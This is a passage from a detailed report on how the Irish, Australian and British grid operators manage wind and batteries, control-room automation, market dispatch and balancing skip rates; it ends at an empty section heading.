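The paper concludes that RoCoF is the main limit on the Irish grid, although voltage problems were more common. It argues that the voltage problems came from a shortage of equipment to absorb reactive power in one part of the network, that the generators falling out of step were also a local matter, and that neither had to do with low inertia. That is a reasonable answer to what limits a low-inertia grid, but the most frequent warning for a controller on shift concerned voltage.

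Unexpectedly, warnings of dangerous falls in frequency came mostly when demand was high, wind was low and inertia was relatively high. Generators and import cables were then heavily loaded, so losing any one of them would remove a lot of power. The paper also points to the risk of losing the line between Ireland and Northern Ireland, which would leave each to balance its own supply and demand. Warnings of dangerous rises came on windy nights with little demand, when an exporting cable might trip. Low inertia was therefore mainly a problem when frequency rose, and data centres now also create a risk of rising frequency.

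The grid can be unsafe even when the software finds no problem. Its estimates can be poor on lower-voltage networks, and staff have to update its models whenever a new plant connects or an owner changes a setting. The simulations also miss instability caused by very fast inverter controls. Hurtado and colleagues report a few cases of slow frequency oscillations and of interactions with turbine shafts, which engineers identified only afterwards.

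### Who orders wind farms to cut output

WSAT and LSAT are advisory tools, and the controllers give the instructions. Val Escudero and colleagues write that controllers regularly change generators' output and the flow between Ireland and Northern Ireland in response to the software's results. Controllers can also test a suggested correction in a separate study before using it.

Another program, the Wind Dispatch Tool, sends instructions to wind farms. Before it was introduced in 2014, controllers instructed each wind farm separately. By about 2020 they could control more than 250 wind farms, and instructing them all this way, at a minute each, would have taken over four hours. With the tool, a controller enters the total wind output the grid can take, and the software divides the cut proportionally among the wind farms. The controller can review and change the new limits, and the tool sends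 them once the controller approves. If a wind farm does not comply, an alarm alerts the controller.

This solves the problem of the volume of instructions, but the controller still decides when to cut output and by how much in total. A fixed rule decides the rest. When a local line is overloaded, the controller instead chooses the wind farms and enters their limits directly.

Around 2020 the operators were also developing a program to plan voltages up to 30 hours ahead. Its designers limited the number of operator actions per hour in a plan, so the program would have to look for one that the staff on shift could carry out, even if more switching gave better voltages. They did not intend the program to send instructions automatically.

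### The other limits

The operators publish their limits every week. The table gives those in EirGrid and SONI's *Weekly Operational Constraints Update* (2026) of 28 August.

| Limit | Value | Earlier value |
|---|---|---|
| SNSP | At most 75% | 50% in 2010 |
| RoCoF | At most 1 Hz per second | 0.5 Hz per second |
| Inertia | At least 28 GVA·s, for now | 23 GVA·s |
| Large conventional units running, whole island | At least 7 | 8 |
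| Of these, in Ireland | At least 4 | 5 |
| Of these, in Northern Ireland | At least 2 | 3 |
| Demand and exports that one fault could remove | At most 900 MW | |
| Battery charging, all sites together | At most 200 MW | |

There are also many local rules. Dublin, for example, needs at least two large units for voltage control. The operators also limit the combined change in flow on the three cables to Britain to 15 MW a minute, which gives controllers time to adjust other plants. At that rate, a 500 MW cable takes at least 67 minutes to go from full import to full export.

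Minimum-unit rules, which Australia also uses, keep gas plants running for their voltage support and inertia. From May 2023 to March 2024, the Irish operators tried running with seven units instead of eight. Conditions allowed this only about 11% of the time, according to the Irish Examiner's special report *EirGrid*, which relies on the company's account.

SONI (2026) announced in May that Northern Ireland could run with two large units instead of three. It says this has already reduced curtailment but gives no figures. The minimum for the whole island is still seven, so when that is the tighter limit, a unit in Ireland has to replace any unit that shuts down in Northern Ireland. EirGrid has put further reductions on hold because of the data centres.

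Neither the weekly notices nor the June 2023 results show which of these limits cuts the most wind power. A rough calculation suggests it depends on demand. At 2,500 MW, with no imports or exports, an SNSP of 75% leaves 625 MW for synchronous plant, or about 90 MW for each of seven units. Large gas units usually cannot run steadily at such low output, so on nights with low demand the seven-unit rule probably cuts wind before the SNSP ceiling does. At 5,000 MW, each unit would have about 180 MW, and the ceiling is more likely to be the limit that cuts wind.

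EirGrid turned down 13.2% of the available wind energy in Ireland in the first half of 2026, and 11.2% of wind and solar together (EirGrid, 2026). Montel's *Curtailed renewables in GB and Ireland 2025* reports that 2.1 TWh was curtailed across the whole island in 2025, and 24% of the available wind in Northern Ireland. These totals include energy lost to system-wide limits, to overloaded local lines, and to surplus, when wind and solar could produce more than the island can use or export. A higher SNSP ceiling would not reduce the losses from surplus or local lines. In a model of 2027 presented at EirGrid and SONI's *Shaping Our Electricity Future Advisory Council Meeting #14* (2026), surplus alone wasted about 2,060 GWh a year, assuming every generator in the recent connection rounds had been built.

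### Batteries enter the schedule

Batteries can store some of that surplus wind power and discharge it later. In November 2025 EirGrid, SONI and the market operator updated their systems so that large batteries could take full part in the real-time electricity market. Energy-Storage.news' *Ireland ‘enters new era’ with battery storage units participating in wholesale market* reported that batteries were entering the wholesale market for the first time.

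EirGrid lists the update among its measures against curtailment but has not published a measured effect. The curtailment figures for early 2026 do not isolate its effect, because wind output reached a record in February and Northern Ireland's unit rule changed in the same half-year. An estimate would have to compare similar days before and after the update, or simulate the same days without the batteries.

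The risk of data centres disconnecting also limits how batteries can be used. The operators cap the batteries' combined charging at 200 MW and keep each one at or below 85% of its storage capacity, so that it has room to absorb power if the data centres disconnect. On a windy night, when spare wind power is most plentiful, controllers may therefore have to stop batteries from storing more of it.

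## Australia's preparations for running entirely on renewables

AEMO, which runs the grid in Australia's eastern and southern states, has adopted Ireland's method of raising limits through live trials. It wants that grid, which serves 23 million people, to be able to run for half an hour without coal or gas. It also says it wants software to take over much of what control room staff do by hand. The most automated part of its work is matching supply to demand, which software has done every five minutes since the market opened in 1998, when Australia had almost no wind or solar power.

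### The first half-hour

AEMO's *Engineering Roadmap to 100% Renewables* (2022) lists the engineering work that must be finished before the first half-hour in which renewables supply all generation. AEMO aimed at a single half-hour because this work usually also prepares the grid for longer periods later. It forecast that by 2025 there would at times be enough renewable power available to meet all demand.

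The roadmap contains 174 actions, and AEMO commits to a batch of them each year. AEMO finished 17 of the 18 for the year to June 2024. By July 2025 it had delivered more than 33 of the next 37 and named 29 more (AEMO, 2025). The finished work includes a specification for grid-forming inverters, standards for electric vehicles, and requirements for turning down rooftop solar in an emergency. Most of it is engineering study and rule-writing, and little of it automates controllers' work.

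AEMO calculates the renewable share by dividing renewable generation by all generation over 30 minutes. It includes an estimate of rooftop solar, which Britain's zero-carbon indicator leaves out. AEMO also counts power from storage as renewable, whatever charged it, so a battery that stored coal power overnight raises the renewable share when it discharges at noon.

### Potential and share

AEMO's *Engineering Roadmap FY2025 Priority Actions Report* (2024) gives two records for October 2023. The renewable share peaked at 72.1%, and the renewable potential peaked at 99.7%. At the second peak, renewable plants could have met 99.7% of demand in that half-hour if they had offered all their available output and the market had taken it. The two records may have come from different half-hours, so the gap between them is only a rough guide to how much power went unused.

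| Measure | Where | Record | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable potential, as a share of demand | Eastern and southern states | 99.7% | October 2023 |
| Renewable share of generation | Eastern and southern states | 72.1% | October 2023 |
| Renewable share of generation | Eastern and southern states | 75.6% | The year before AEMO's July 2025 report |
| Renewable share of generation | Western Australia's separate grid | 85.1% | The year before AEMO's July 2025 report |
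| Rooftop solar, as a share of demand | South Australia | 101.7% | 31 December 2023 |

Prices account for much of the gap. On sunny middays, rooftop panels cut the demand that large plants have to meet, and the market price often falls below zero. Wind and solar farms that offered their power at a higher price then have to reduce output. AEMO attributes 68% of the wind and solar curtailment in 2023 to such market responses and most of the rest to network limits. No control room tool would have recovered that 68%, because the owners did not want to sell at the market price.

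Owners also have a reason to keep coal stations running at midday, even at a loss. The stations take many hours, sometimes days, to restart, and the owners want to sell power in the evening. AEMO worries about the evening too, because if every coal unit were off at noon, the grid would need enough gas, hydro and storage to manage without them. The first half-hour at 100% renewables may therefore need renewable potential well above 100% of demand, or AEMO may have to keep some fossil-fuelled plant running for later in the day.

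So far, prices have usually limited renewable output before security limits have. AEMO warns that this could change as wind and solar capacity grows, so it is working on the security limits now.

### South Australia's last gas units

South Australia is the state closest to running without fossil fuels, and its security limits are the easiest to see. According to PowerRunner's *South Australia* (2022), a consultant's report for the transmission company ElectraNet, the state first reached 100% wind and solar in October 2021. On 16 October 2022, rooftop panels alone produced 1,220 MW, or 92% of the state's demand, leaving only about 100 MW for large plants to supply.

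Like Britain's count of 87 clean hours, those percentages compare output with local demand, so gas units may still be running even at 100%. Some gas units were running on 31 December 2023, when rooftop solar exceeded demand. The measure in AEMO's roadmap divides by total generation, so such a period falls short of 100%.

The gas units ran partly because South Australia needs them for system strength, the grid's ability to hold the shape and timing of its voltage wave when something disturbs it. Most inverters track the wave and adjust their output to match. Where the grid is weak, an inverter's output shifts the wave it is tracking, so it may keep correcting for changes it caused. Nearby inverters can do the same, and the voltage begins to oscillate. Synchronous machines, such as the gas units, resist this because they produce their own voltage wave as they rotate.

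ElectraNet installed four synchronous condensers in 2021, and AEMO cut the required number of large gas units from four to two. The requirement was still two in December 2022, when AEMO and ElectraNet were studying whether to relax it. In August 2024 AEMO still listed reductions in the minimum number of synchronous generators among future changes.

AEMO calls each such limit a "hold point". As in Ireland, moving past one involves studies and then a reversible trial, but in Australia the transmission company does the studies, and AEMO turns the company's advice into equations that constrain the dispatch software. Hold points can also apply to the number of inverters in service or the amount of uncontrollable rooftop solar.

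This work takes months, so human reaction speed does not affect it, but it requires a lot of analysis. PowerRunner reports that AEMO needs limit advice from ElectraNet faster and in larger volumes, and that more control room operating instructions need updating. Engineers outside the control room do this work.

### The case for automating the control room

AEMO's *Operations Technology Roadmap* (2022) argues explicitly for automation. AEMO and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, commissioned it from EPRI and other consultants, and the system operators of Texas, California, Denmark, Ireland and Great Britain contributed. The roadmap identifies 50 gaps in what AEMO's tools and processes could do.

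In 2022, AEMO staff manually managed some of the limits on lines and transformers between the computer system that monitors the physical grid and the one that runs the market. AEMO had tools to test whether the grid would stay stable after a fault, but none for frequency in the eastern and southern states. It also had poor data on rooftop solar and batteries, and several teams maintained separate models of the same network.

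Under the plan for voltage, control would shift to software in stages. The software would first warn of upcoming problems, then propose corrections and pass them to the market system, and by about 2030 move "towards automated control actions". Line limits would follow a similar path, and software would study planned outages under staff supervision. Staff would be able to return to manual processes at any time.

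*Control Room of the Future Research Roadmap* (Kelly, McGuinness and colleagues, 2021), which EPRI wrote for CSIRO, describes future operators as "effective supervisors" of a more automated power system. Software would eventually control all parts of the grid, and people would step in as they do in the G-PST Consortium's vision. The roadmap compares the operator's role to that of a pilot using autopilot. It also warns that people who rarely act may lose track of what the software is doing, and it recommends training them to decide when and how to take over.

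Another risk is that automatic tools may work against one another. In the plan's example, software that adjusts voltages could worsen an overload elsewhere. If a second tool corrected the overload and upset the voltage again, the two could keep reversing each other's changes. A controller who approves each action might notice this, but someone supervising the tools would have to spot a pattern across several screens.

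AEMO committed to reducing manual work before anyone had published a measure of it. Its *Operations Technology Program* (2023), presented to the Australian Energy Market Commission in March 2023, says that the "trend over time must be a reduction in manual activities". AEMO justifies this by the pace of change on the grid, and the slides contain no measurement of how much manual work there is. The 2021 plan had listed workload assessments among the things that Australian control rooms lacked.

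The cost estimate is also rough. The consultants compared the planned spending of five system operators and scaled it by peak demand, which produced an estimate for AEMO of A$11 million to A$43 million a year, with a middle figure of about A$21 million. They caution that some of the tools they propose do not exist as products and may not be possible.

### Two operators and 28 applications

Researchers at Monash University have since watched AEMO's staff at work. AEMO always has two operators on shift in each of two control rooms, one in New South Wales and one in Queensland. For *Control Room of the Future*, Goodwin, Vered and colleagues (2026) put eye-tracking glasses on an operator with about two years' experience and a specialist with five during a day of mandatory training. The pair worked through three simulated situations of about an hour each: a routine shift, a shortage of reserves,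 and a sudden network event. The researchers also spent a day in the live control room and held a workshop with ten AEMO control room specialists.

The training scenarios used 28 applications on seven screens at each desk, with 10 to 12 of them in heavy use. The more experienced participant spent two and a half minutes investigating an alarm about a tripped line, using ten windows from four applications and switching between them 14 times, about once every 11 seconds. A longer task, which combined an alarm with changes to network limits, involved 12 switches in six and a half minutes.

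Alarms also did not bring up the relevant written procedures, so operators had to search through menus and documents for them and check whether each step applied. Goodwin and colleagues describe this as especially time-consuming but did not time it.

The study had two participants and analysed only a few minutes in detail, so its numbers illustrate the problem but cannot give an average. The training room may also have exaggerated the switching, because participants could carry out actions on only one of the seven screens and kept moving windows to it, though operators told the researchers that they also prefer to act on that screen in the live room. The study had no earlier measurements for comparison, so it cannot show that the effort has grown or that wind and solar caused it, and linking an alarm to its procedure would have helped just as much when coal supplied the grid.

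Workshop participants wanted software to handle routine tasks, filter alarms, prepare shift handovers and suggest procedures, while people kept oversight. Much of the observed effort went into finding and comparing information. Better links between the 28 applications could reduce that effort without letting software make decisions.

### A market that clears every five minutes

Dispatch in the eastern and southern states is already largely closed-loop. Generator and battery operators tell AEMO how much they will produce at each of up to ten prices. Every five minutes, software finds the cheapest combination of these offers that meets expected demand in each state. It also selects providers of frequency services, including the one-second service. The solution must account for how fast each plant can change its output and satisfy equations that represent security limits. These equations might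 cap the flow on a line, for example, or South Australia's wind and solar output when only two gas units are running.

The software then sends each plant a target for the end of the five minutes, and the plant is expected to move towards it at a steady rate. Plants under automatic generation control also receive corrections every few seconds. Wind and solar farms may usually produce as much as the weather allows, unless the software caps their output at a lower level.

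Controllers at AEMO check forecasts, add or change limits, and direct a plant outside the market when they must, but they don't approve these targets one by one. Their authority is therefore mostly over the inputs to the calculation. A wrong limit can affect hundreds of targets at once, and staff may have to work out which input caused a strange result.

Until October 2021 the market dispatched plants every five minutes but paid them a half-hourly price, which was the average of the six five-minute prices. If the second of those prices were A$15,000 per megawatt-hour and the other five were A$50, every plant that ran at any time in the half-hour would receive the average, about A$2,542.

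| Plant | Energy sold | Paid on the half-hour average | Paid on each five-minute price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 MW battery that ran only during the spike | 5 MWh | A$12,700 | A$75,000 |
| 60 MW gas turbine that ran for the 20 minutes after it | 20 MWh | A$50,800 | A$1,000 |

The old rule paid the late gas turbine four times as much as the battery that had helped when power was scarce. It also encouraged generators to make very low offers after a price spike, so that they could sell as much as possible at the high average price. The Australian Energy Market Commission decided in 2017 to pay on each five-minute price, and the change took effect on 1 October 2021. The change added no dispatch decisions for AEMO, which already calculated dispatch every five minutes.

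The companies that trade on the market had to make the bigger adjustment. A day now has 288 payment periods instead of 48, and in each one a battery's owner has to decide whether to charge, discharge, hold energy for later or offer frequency services. The ten prices in an offer are fixed the day before, but owners can move their megawatts between them until shortly before dispatch. Reviewing the offer for every period would take a trader's attention every five minutes, day and night, so many battery owners use bidding software, such as Autobidder, which Tesla supplied for the Hornsdale battery. People choose the software's limits and strategy, and it revises the offers.

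Algorithms now generate many of the offers, and another algorithm selects among them. This removes a lot of routine work, but it also means several owners' programs may react to the same forecast price in the same five minutes. AEMO's controllers see the resulting change in output but may not know why it happened.

### Europe's fifteen minutes

Most of the European Union moved its day-ahead electricity auctions from hourly to 15-minute prices for delivery from 1 October 2025. Shorter periods let sellers follow the morning rise and evening fall of solar power more closely. If supply has to grow by 4 GW in an hour, hourly trading encourages one large step at the start of the hour, while 15-minute trading can divide it into four steps of about 1 GW. Smaller steps disturb the frequency less and leave less for the system operator to correct.

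The European change resembles Australia's five-minute payments more than its five-minute dispatch. Europe's auctions fix trades the day before, then most power station owners schedule their own plants and system operators correct the remaining imbalances with reserves. Australia's software sets targets for the plants directly, minutes before delivery. A shorter trading period therefore does not by itself shift control from people to software, although it gives traders good reason to automate their trading.

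### When the market stopped in June 2022

AEMO published its case for automating the control room in the same month that its market failed and staff had to direct power stations manually. The crisis came mainly from coal and gas. Several coal units had broken down, others were out for maintenance, and some power stations were short of fuel. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also pushed up international coal and gas prices. Winter had started cold, and low wind and solar output on some days tightened supply further.

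A safeguard then made things worse. The rules cap the price in a state when its five-minute prices over seven days add up to more than a set total. That total was A$1,359,100, equivalent to an average of about A$674 per megawatt-hour. Queensland passed it on 12 June, and New South Wales, Victoria and South Australia followed the next day. The cap then limited prices there to A$300 per megawatt-hour.

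The A$300 that gas plants could earn per megawatt-hour was less than many of them spent on fuel. Gas prices in the main eastern markets had also reached a cap, of A$40 per gigajoule, so a turbine that needed 10 gigajoules to produce a megawatt-hour spent A$400 on fuel. Owners withdrew their offers, and AEMO's software had too few plants to choose from even though many of the machines could run. Owners are entitled to compensation when AEMO directs their plants to run, so waiting for a direction was often the better choice.

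AEMO reported directing about 5 GW of generation on 14 June alone, roughly a sixth of what the grid needs on a winter evening. Staff had to find out which plants could run and how long their fuel would last, then instruct each one while running the rest of the grid. The next afternoon AEMO suspended the market in all its regions for the first time, saying it could no longer operate the market or the grid reliably in that way. It lifted the suspension on 24 June.

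The difficulty was the number of directions, since a direction to start a power station leaves minutes or hours to act. The extra work arose because a price cap had cut off the offers that the automatic system depended on. More automation in the control room might have helped staff keep track of the directions, but it would not have made a plant profitable at A$300. The market's rule-makers addressed the cause more directly by doubling the cap to A$600 from December 2022.

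### Who pays for more staff and software

Transmission companies have their own control rooms, and customers pay for them. The Australian Energy Regulator decides how much each company may recover from customers, usually for five years at a time. ElectraNet used PowerRunner's report to support its request for the five years from July 2023. The consultants recommended 19 to 26 more staff, of whom 8 to 11 would work in network operations, either in the control room or on its computer systems. Staffing one desk around the clock takes at least five people, so those 8 to 11 would be enough for one or perhaps two more desks.

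PowerRunner argues that existing staff are working at or above full capacity and that some functions depend on one person's knowledge, though it says the staff have managed the risks successfully so far. As an illustration, it estimates that an eight-hour statewide blackout would cost A$460 million. If each new employee cost A$250,000 a year, 26 of them would cost A$32.5 million over five years. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the chance of one such blackout in that time by about seven percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect from staff, though they would also bring smaller benefits, such as fewer cancelled outages.

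The regulator usually starts from what an efficient company has been spending and adds money for costs that are clearly new, such as those of meeting new legal obligations. Several tasks in the request involve such costs, including planning for system strength under a recent rule and contributing to AEMO's yearly review of risks. A general increase in control-room complexity is harder to prove because it requires evidence of how busy staff were before and after.

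Transgrid runs the transmission network in New South Wales. Kelly (2025), in *Evolving Transgrid's Operational Technology (OT) Capability*, reports that the number of generator operators dealing with its control centre more than quadrupled between 2015 and 2024, while the number of generation connections almost doubled. These figures count the companies and plants that may call or need instructions, not how many do. Kelly recommends ten technology investments, including a new training simulator, automatic searches of operating manuals and software that finds the root cause of a flood of alarms. He also advises Transgrid to set out their risks and benefits in more detail.

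ElectraNet asked PowerRunner how many more skilled staff it needed, and Transgrid asked EPRI only about technology. Each consultant found a need for what it had been asked to assess, and neither compared the cost of another controller with that of software that would do the same work. Kelly, an EPRI engineer, also led the 2021 plan for CSIRO and co-wrote the paper by Marot and colleagues on future control centres, so the Australian documents are less independent of one another than they may appear.

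## Instruction volume and skipped batteries in Great Britain's Balancing Mechanism

Like Australia's dispatch software, the British control room chooses among generators' offers, but its engineers used to send nearly every instruction themselves, one unit at a time. This put batteries at a disadvantage, and their owners complained that engineers kept skipping them and paying more for gas. The owners' campaign pushed NESO to publish a monthly measure of how often that happens. Britain therefore has a regular measure of how well its control room uses the market's offers, which the Australian case for automation lacked.

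### One gas unit or 24 battery instructions

Generators and battery owners in Britain sell power for each half-hour and give NESO their final plans an hour before delivery. NESO then corrects any imbalance through the Balancing Mechanism, a market in which it is the only buyer. Each unit quotes up to five pairs of prices, each with an offer for producing more than planned and a bid for producing less. A battery can meet an offer by discharging and a bid by charging. When NESO accepts a price, it sends the unit an instruction with a set output and end time.

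Suppose an engineer needs another 300 MW for two hours. A large gas unit that is already running may be able to supply all of it on one instruction. Batteries of 50 MW would need six instructions, renewed every half-hour, because under the 30-minute rule owners declare only the output a battery could sustain for that long. A battery with 10 MWh left declares 20 MW, and the engineer cannot count on it for longer than 30 minutes. Over two hours, the six batteries would need 24 instructions, or 48 under the previous 15-minute rule. Batteries' speed makes them very useful for balancing, but instructing them by hand is laborious.

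More than 500 units joined the Balancing Mechanism between April 2021 and late 2024, an increase of 55%, according to NESO. The number of instructions has grown much faster. *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps* (Dyke, 2026) reports over 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, or about one every 13 seconds. Dyke, who directs system operations at NESO, does not define an action. He is probably counting accepted bids and offers, in which case the figure overstates the number of human decisions, because one command can now send instructions to hundreds of units.

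NESO's new dispatch platform has inflated the number of instructions by making small ones easier to send. In the year after it started, battery instructions rose by 940% but the use of batteries rose by only 290%. If "use" means energy, the average instruction moved about 38% as much energy as before (3.9 / 10.4). The volume of balancing grew far more slowly than the number of instructions. According to NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026), it more than doubled in a decade and rose by 17% in the year to March 2025.

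In late 2023, three engineers on each shift dispatched the whole system. One handled the north, one the south and the small units, and one batteries and pumped storage. A full-time battery engineer joined them in 2025. If four engineers had shared June's 200,000 actions equally, each would have handled one every 52 seconds, day and night. At that pace, an engineer has little time to compare an instruction with the alternatives.

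### What counts as a skip

In early 2023, National Grid ESO, NESO's predecessor, attached reason codes to actions it had taken out of price order. Only 0.3% to 0.4% of actions lacked a code, according to NESO's *Answers to your questions*. The Electricity Storage Network, an industry group, used a different measure, complaining in an open letter that large batteries had an average skip rate of 80% between November 2022 and May 2023. Battery owners also objected that most of the reason codes were as vague as "zonal management" or "frequency", so an action with a code could still lack a good explanation.

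The operator hired the consultancy LCP Delta to find a common method. LCP Delta's *BM Skip Rates Phase 2 Report* (2024) takes five minutes at a time and treats bids and offers separately. It adds up the energy that the control room accepted, then lines up the available units from cheapest to dearest until they would have supplied the same amount. Any unit in that line that the control room did not use is a skip:

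Skip rate = cheapest volume left unused / total volume accepted

Take three units in a period when the control room needs 100 MW.

| Unit | Offer price | Available | Accepted | Among the cheapest 100 MW? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery A | £80/MWh | 50 MW | 50 MW | Yes |
| Battery B | £90/MWh | 50 MW | None | Yes, so this is a skip |
| Gas unit | £110/MWh | 100 MW | 50 MW | No |

The skip rate is 50 / 100, or 50%. Over five minutes, 50 MW comes to about 4.2 MWh, so choosing gas that was £20/MWh more expensive cost customers about £83 extra.

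If the engineer had instead raised the gas unit to support the voltage nearby, NESO would tag the instruction as a system action, meaning one taken to manage the network, and the calculation would exclude it. That would leave 50 MW of balancing, for which Battery A was the cheapest source, so the skip rate would be zero. The instructions are the same in both versions, so the skip rate depends on whether NESO has tagged them correctly.

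LCP Delta calls the rate without those actions the "post system action" skip rate. NESO also defined a broader rate, which divides the skipped volume by everything it accepted, including the network actions. If the control room had accepted another 100 MW to relieve an overloaded line in those five minutes, the broader rate would be 50 / 200, or 25%. In late 2024 NESO used five days of data to put the broader rate for offers at 20% to 25%, while LCP Delta put its narrower rate at 46% for January to July of that year. The larger denominator probably explains much of the gap.

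An earlier version of LCP Delta's method, close to the one the owners used, exaggerated the skip rate because it counted as skipped every unused unit cheaper than the most expensive one accepted. If the control room accepts 500 MW and another 750 MW was cheaper than the most expensive unit accepted, the method gives a skip rate of 750 / 1,250, or 60%, although the control room did not need the extra 750 MW. For offers in 2023, it gave 87%, compared with 71% under the newer method.

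LCP Delta removed unsuitable volume in steps. The table shows the skip rate after each one, for all technologies from January to July 2024.

| Removed at this step | Offers | Bids |
|---|---|---|
| Trades outside the Balancing Mechanism, offers from wind farms | 71% | 84% |
| Plants too slow to use in time | 69% | 83% |
| Actions for network or frequency reasons | 67% | 69% |
| Reversals of earlier instructions | 57% | 56% |
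| Remaining units that need more than 30 minutes' notice | 46% | 51% |

Removing the network and frequency actions lowered the skip rate by 14 percentage points for bids but only two for offers. The network therefore seems to explain more of the apparent skipping when the control room cuts output than when it raises output.

NESO bases its monthly headline skip rate on the last row, which covers less than a quarter of the energy that NESO bought or sold back. In the totals it presented in January 2026, the control room had accepted about 22,600 GWh, and 5,000 GWh of that remained after these steps.

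### What the engineer approves

The Open Balancing Platform, which NESO is building to replace its old dispatch software, began sending bulk instructions to batteries and small units in December 2023. According to NESO, the old software works out the cheapest output for each unit every five minutes and adds the results up into a target for each zone, which may be a region or a type of unit such as batteries. The national balancing engineer checks the targets, and the engineer responsible for the zone accepts one. The new platform then chooses which units will meet the target and automatically creates and sends their instructions.

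The engineer thus approves only the total, and no one approves the individual instructions. Ireland's Wind Dispatch Tool works in much the same way, except that it divides a cut in output proportionally among wind farms, while the British optimiser selects units by price and physical capability. British engineers can still instruct any unit by hand through the old system.

For most of the platform's first year, the old software gave no usable target for the battery zone, so busy engineers estimated by hand how much the batteries should do in total. The new platform then chose which batteries to use. If an engineer set the target too low, batteries were skipped as a group, however well the platform chose among them. NESO planned a change for October 2024 that would end the manual estimates.

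NESO has since developed a national optimiser that compares units across all zones. In January 2026 it was due to start running alongside the old software, and NESO expected it to be setting the targets by May. Engineers have still had to manually copy in decisions about which power stations start and stop. They have also had to use the old and new systems side by side, which NESO concedes is challenging.

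Some instructions failed because they have to start and stop at a whole number of megawatts and on a whole minute. A unit changing its output by 20 MW over seven minutes is never at a whole number of megawatts on any whole minute in between, so the software had to shift the start or end of the instruction. The shift could breach one of the unit's own limits, and NESO then had to void the instruction. After fixes, these failures fell to less than 0.1% of volume.

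Missing data is a larger problem, because the 30-minute rule gives engineers no information about what a battery can do after that half hour. Under a grid code change known as GC0166, owners instead submit how much energy NESO may take from or put into each battery, after setting aside what they have promised elsewhere. For example, if a 50 MW battery holds 60 MWh and needs 20 MWh of it for a reserve contract, an engineer could count on 25 MWh under the old rule. The new data would show 40 MWh, enough for 48 minutes at full power.

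Owners must keep these figures accurate up to 42 hours ahead, and NESO will combine them with models of each battery to plan the evening peak. The code change took effect in November 2025, but NESO did not expect to use the data until June 2026 and planned to switch batteries to it one at a time. The old dispatch software was due to keep assuming 30 minutes, so in the summer of 2026 the control room was probably using the new data for some batteries and the 30-minute assumption for others.

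### Better in winter than in July

The table gives the combined skip rate for bids and offers. The figures for January to May come from *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy* (Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from NESO's *Incentives July 2026 Report* (2026).

| Month | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January | 43% | 31% |
| February | 41% | 29% |
| March | 38% | 30% |
| April | 42% | 31% |
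| May | 39% | 30% |
| June | Not given | 35% |
| July | 42% | 39% |

Dyke describes progress from 43% in January 2025 to 32% that December. Both figures appear to use the same measure as the 39% for July 2026, but they come from different seasons, so July is better compared with the previous July. The year-on-year improvement was 12 points in January but only 2.4 in July.

Kirk Wilson and colleagues at NESO scheduled several changes to the method from 25 June 2026, including the use of the new battery data. NESO's July report still describes the use of that data as a future change, so the July figure probably uses the old method. Later figures may not be comparable, and NESO warns that changes to the method could raise or lower the rate.

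In February 2026, *Skip Rate Reduction Target* (Dyke, 2026) set a target average skip rate of 30% for January to June. The actual average was 31%, and June alone caused the miss. Many in the industry had asked for equal skip rates across technologies, but Dyke declined to set a target for each one. He also declined to add a carbon measure, partly because NESO already tracks its zero-carbon ambition separately.

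Batteries did better than the average at first. Their skip rate fell from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 38% in the first half of 2026, according to ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026). In July 2026 it was about 44%, the same as in July 2025, while the rate for large gas units fell from 38% to 26% over that year.

The new platform's effect on skip rates is uncertain. LCP Delta found that the skip rate for battery offers fell from 92% in 2023 to 81% in the first seven months of 2024, and for battery bids from 94% to 77%. NESO cited LCP Delta when it attributed improvements of this size to the platform, but LCP Delta had written that the platform's effect was difficult to isolate and that measuring it was not the purpose of the report. During 2025 NESO also added the battery engineer, held more automatic response and improved its forecasts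 and software, so nobody can tell which of these changes helped most.

### More batteries on offer, no more accepted

In September 2026 Modo Energy, which sells analysis to the energy industry, reported that batteries offered more than twice as much volume in summer 2026 as in summer 2025, but that NESO accepted almost exactly the same amount in both. Modo Energy's *Battery skip rates in the Balancing Mechanism are worsening in 2026* (2026) puts battery earnings at £64,000 per megawatt per year in both summers, although power was 54% more expensive in the second.

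That seems to contradict NESO's figures, which show batteries being used more than ever. In July 2025, the control room used 77 GWh of the 138 GWh of battery volume that was among the cheapest available, and skipped the rest. In July 2026, it used 208 GWh out of 374 GWh. But NESO's figures combine charging and discharging, while Modo Energy's comparison covers only offers to discharge. About 147 GWh of the 208 GWh was charging. Both accounts can be right if most of the growth came from batteries that NESO paid to charge or let charge at a low price.

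A doubling of offers does not by itself show that engineers skipped more of them. The control room buys only what the system needs, and the offers it needed for balancing fell from 297 GWh in June to 226 GWh in July. Britain's battery capacity also grew from about 5 GW in late 2024 to 7.5 GW at the end of 2025, and if batteries share a fixed need, each one is used less as more are built. The skip rate is a fairer test because it measures only whether the control room passed over cheaper units that it could have used. The skip rate for batteries was no lower in July 2026 than a year earlier, and it was much higher than the rate for large gas units.

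### What a skip costs, and whom

NESO estimates that skips cost customers about £2.9 million a month in 2025 (£35 million a year), or 3.5% of what it spent on balancing energy in the mechanism. The estimate leaves out units that provide a mandatory frequency service. LCP Delta repeated the calculation in *Materiality of skip rates* (2025) and got exactly the same answer, although it took NESO's list of skipped units as given.

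NESO considers the estimate too high because it assumes engineers could have foreseen everything. It also treats each five-minute period separately, so it doesn't account for the possibility that a battery discharged now may be empty when the control room needs it more.

Skipping a battery costs its owner more than it costs customers. In the three-unit example, for each megawatt-hour that came from gas instead of Battery B, customers lost £20 and the owner of Battery B lost £90, less the cost of recharging. A practice that adds little to bills can therefore ruin the business case for a battery. Investors told LCP Delta that skip rates were "a country mile" higher than they had projected, and one owner reported a battery that had sat idle for up to two years. LCP Delta interviewed only ten people, all with money at stake, though a workshop of about 90 people raised similar complaints.

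NESO argues that the skip rate can never reach zero. In January 2026 it estimated the minimum at 21% or more, using a simplified analysis and limited data. Some gas units run below full output because they must be ready to correct the frequency, so the control room cannot use their spare capacity, even when it is cheap. Other units cannot change output as quickly as the calculation assumes.

The measure also penalises some sensible choices. A gas unit may have a low price in one half-hour and higher prices in the half-hours before and after. To have it at full output for the cheap half-hour, an engineer must start raising its output early and lower it afterwards, which means buying a little energy at the higher prices. This may well be the cheapest option overall, but the calculation records the energy at either end as out of price order and counts a cheaper unit as skipped.

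If the 21% minimum is right, at most a little under half of July's 39% was avoidable. NESO has an interest in a high minimum, and its stage-by-stage method already excludes much of what engineers cannot reach, but the physical reasons NESO gives are sound.

### Workload, software, data or the network

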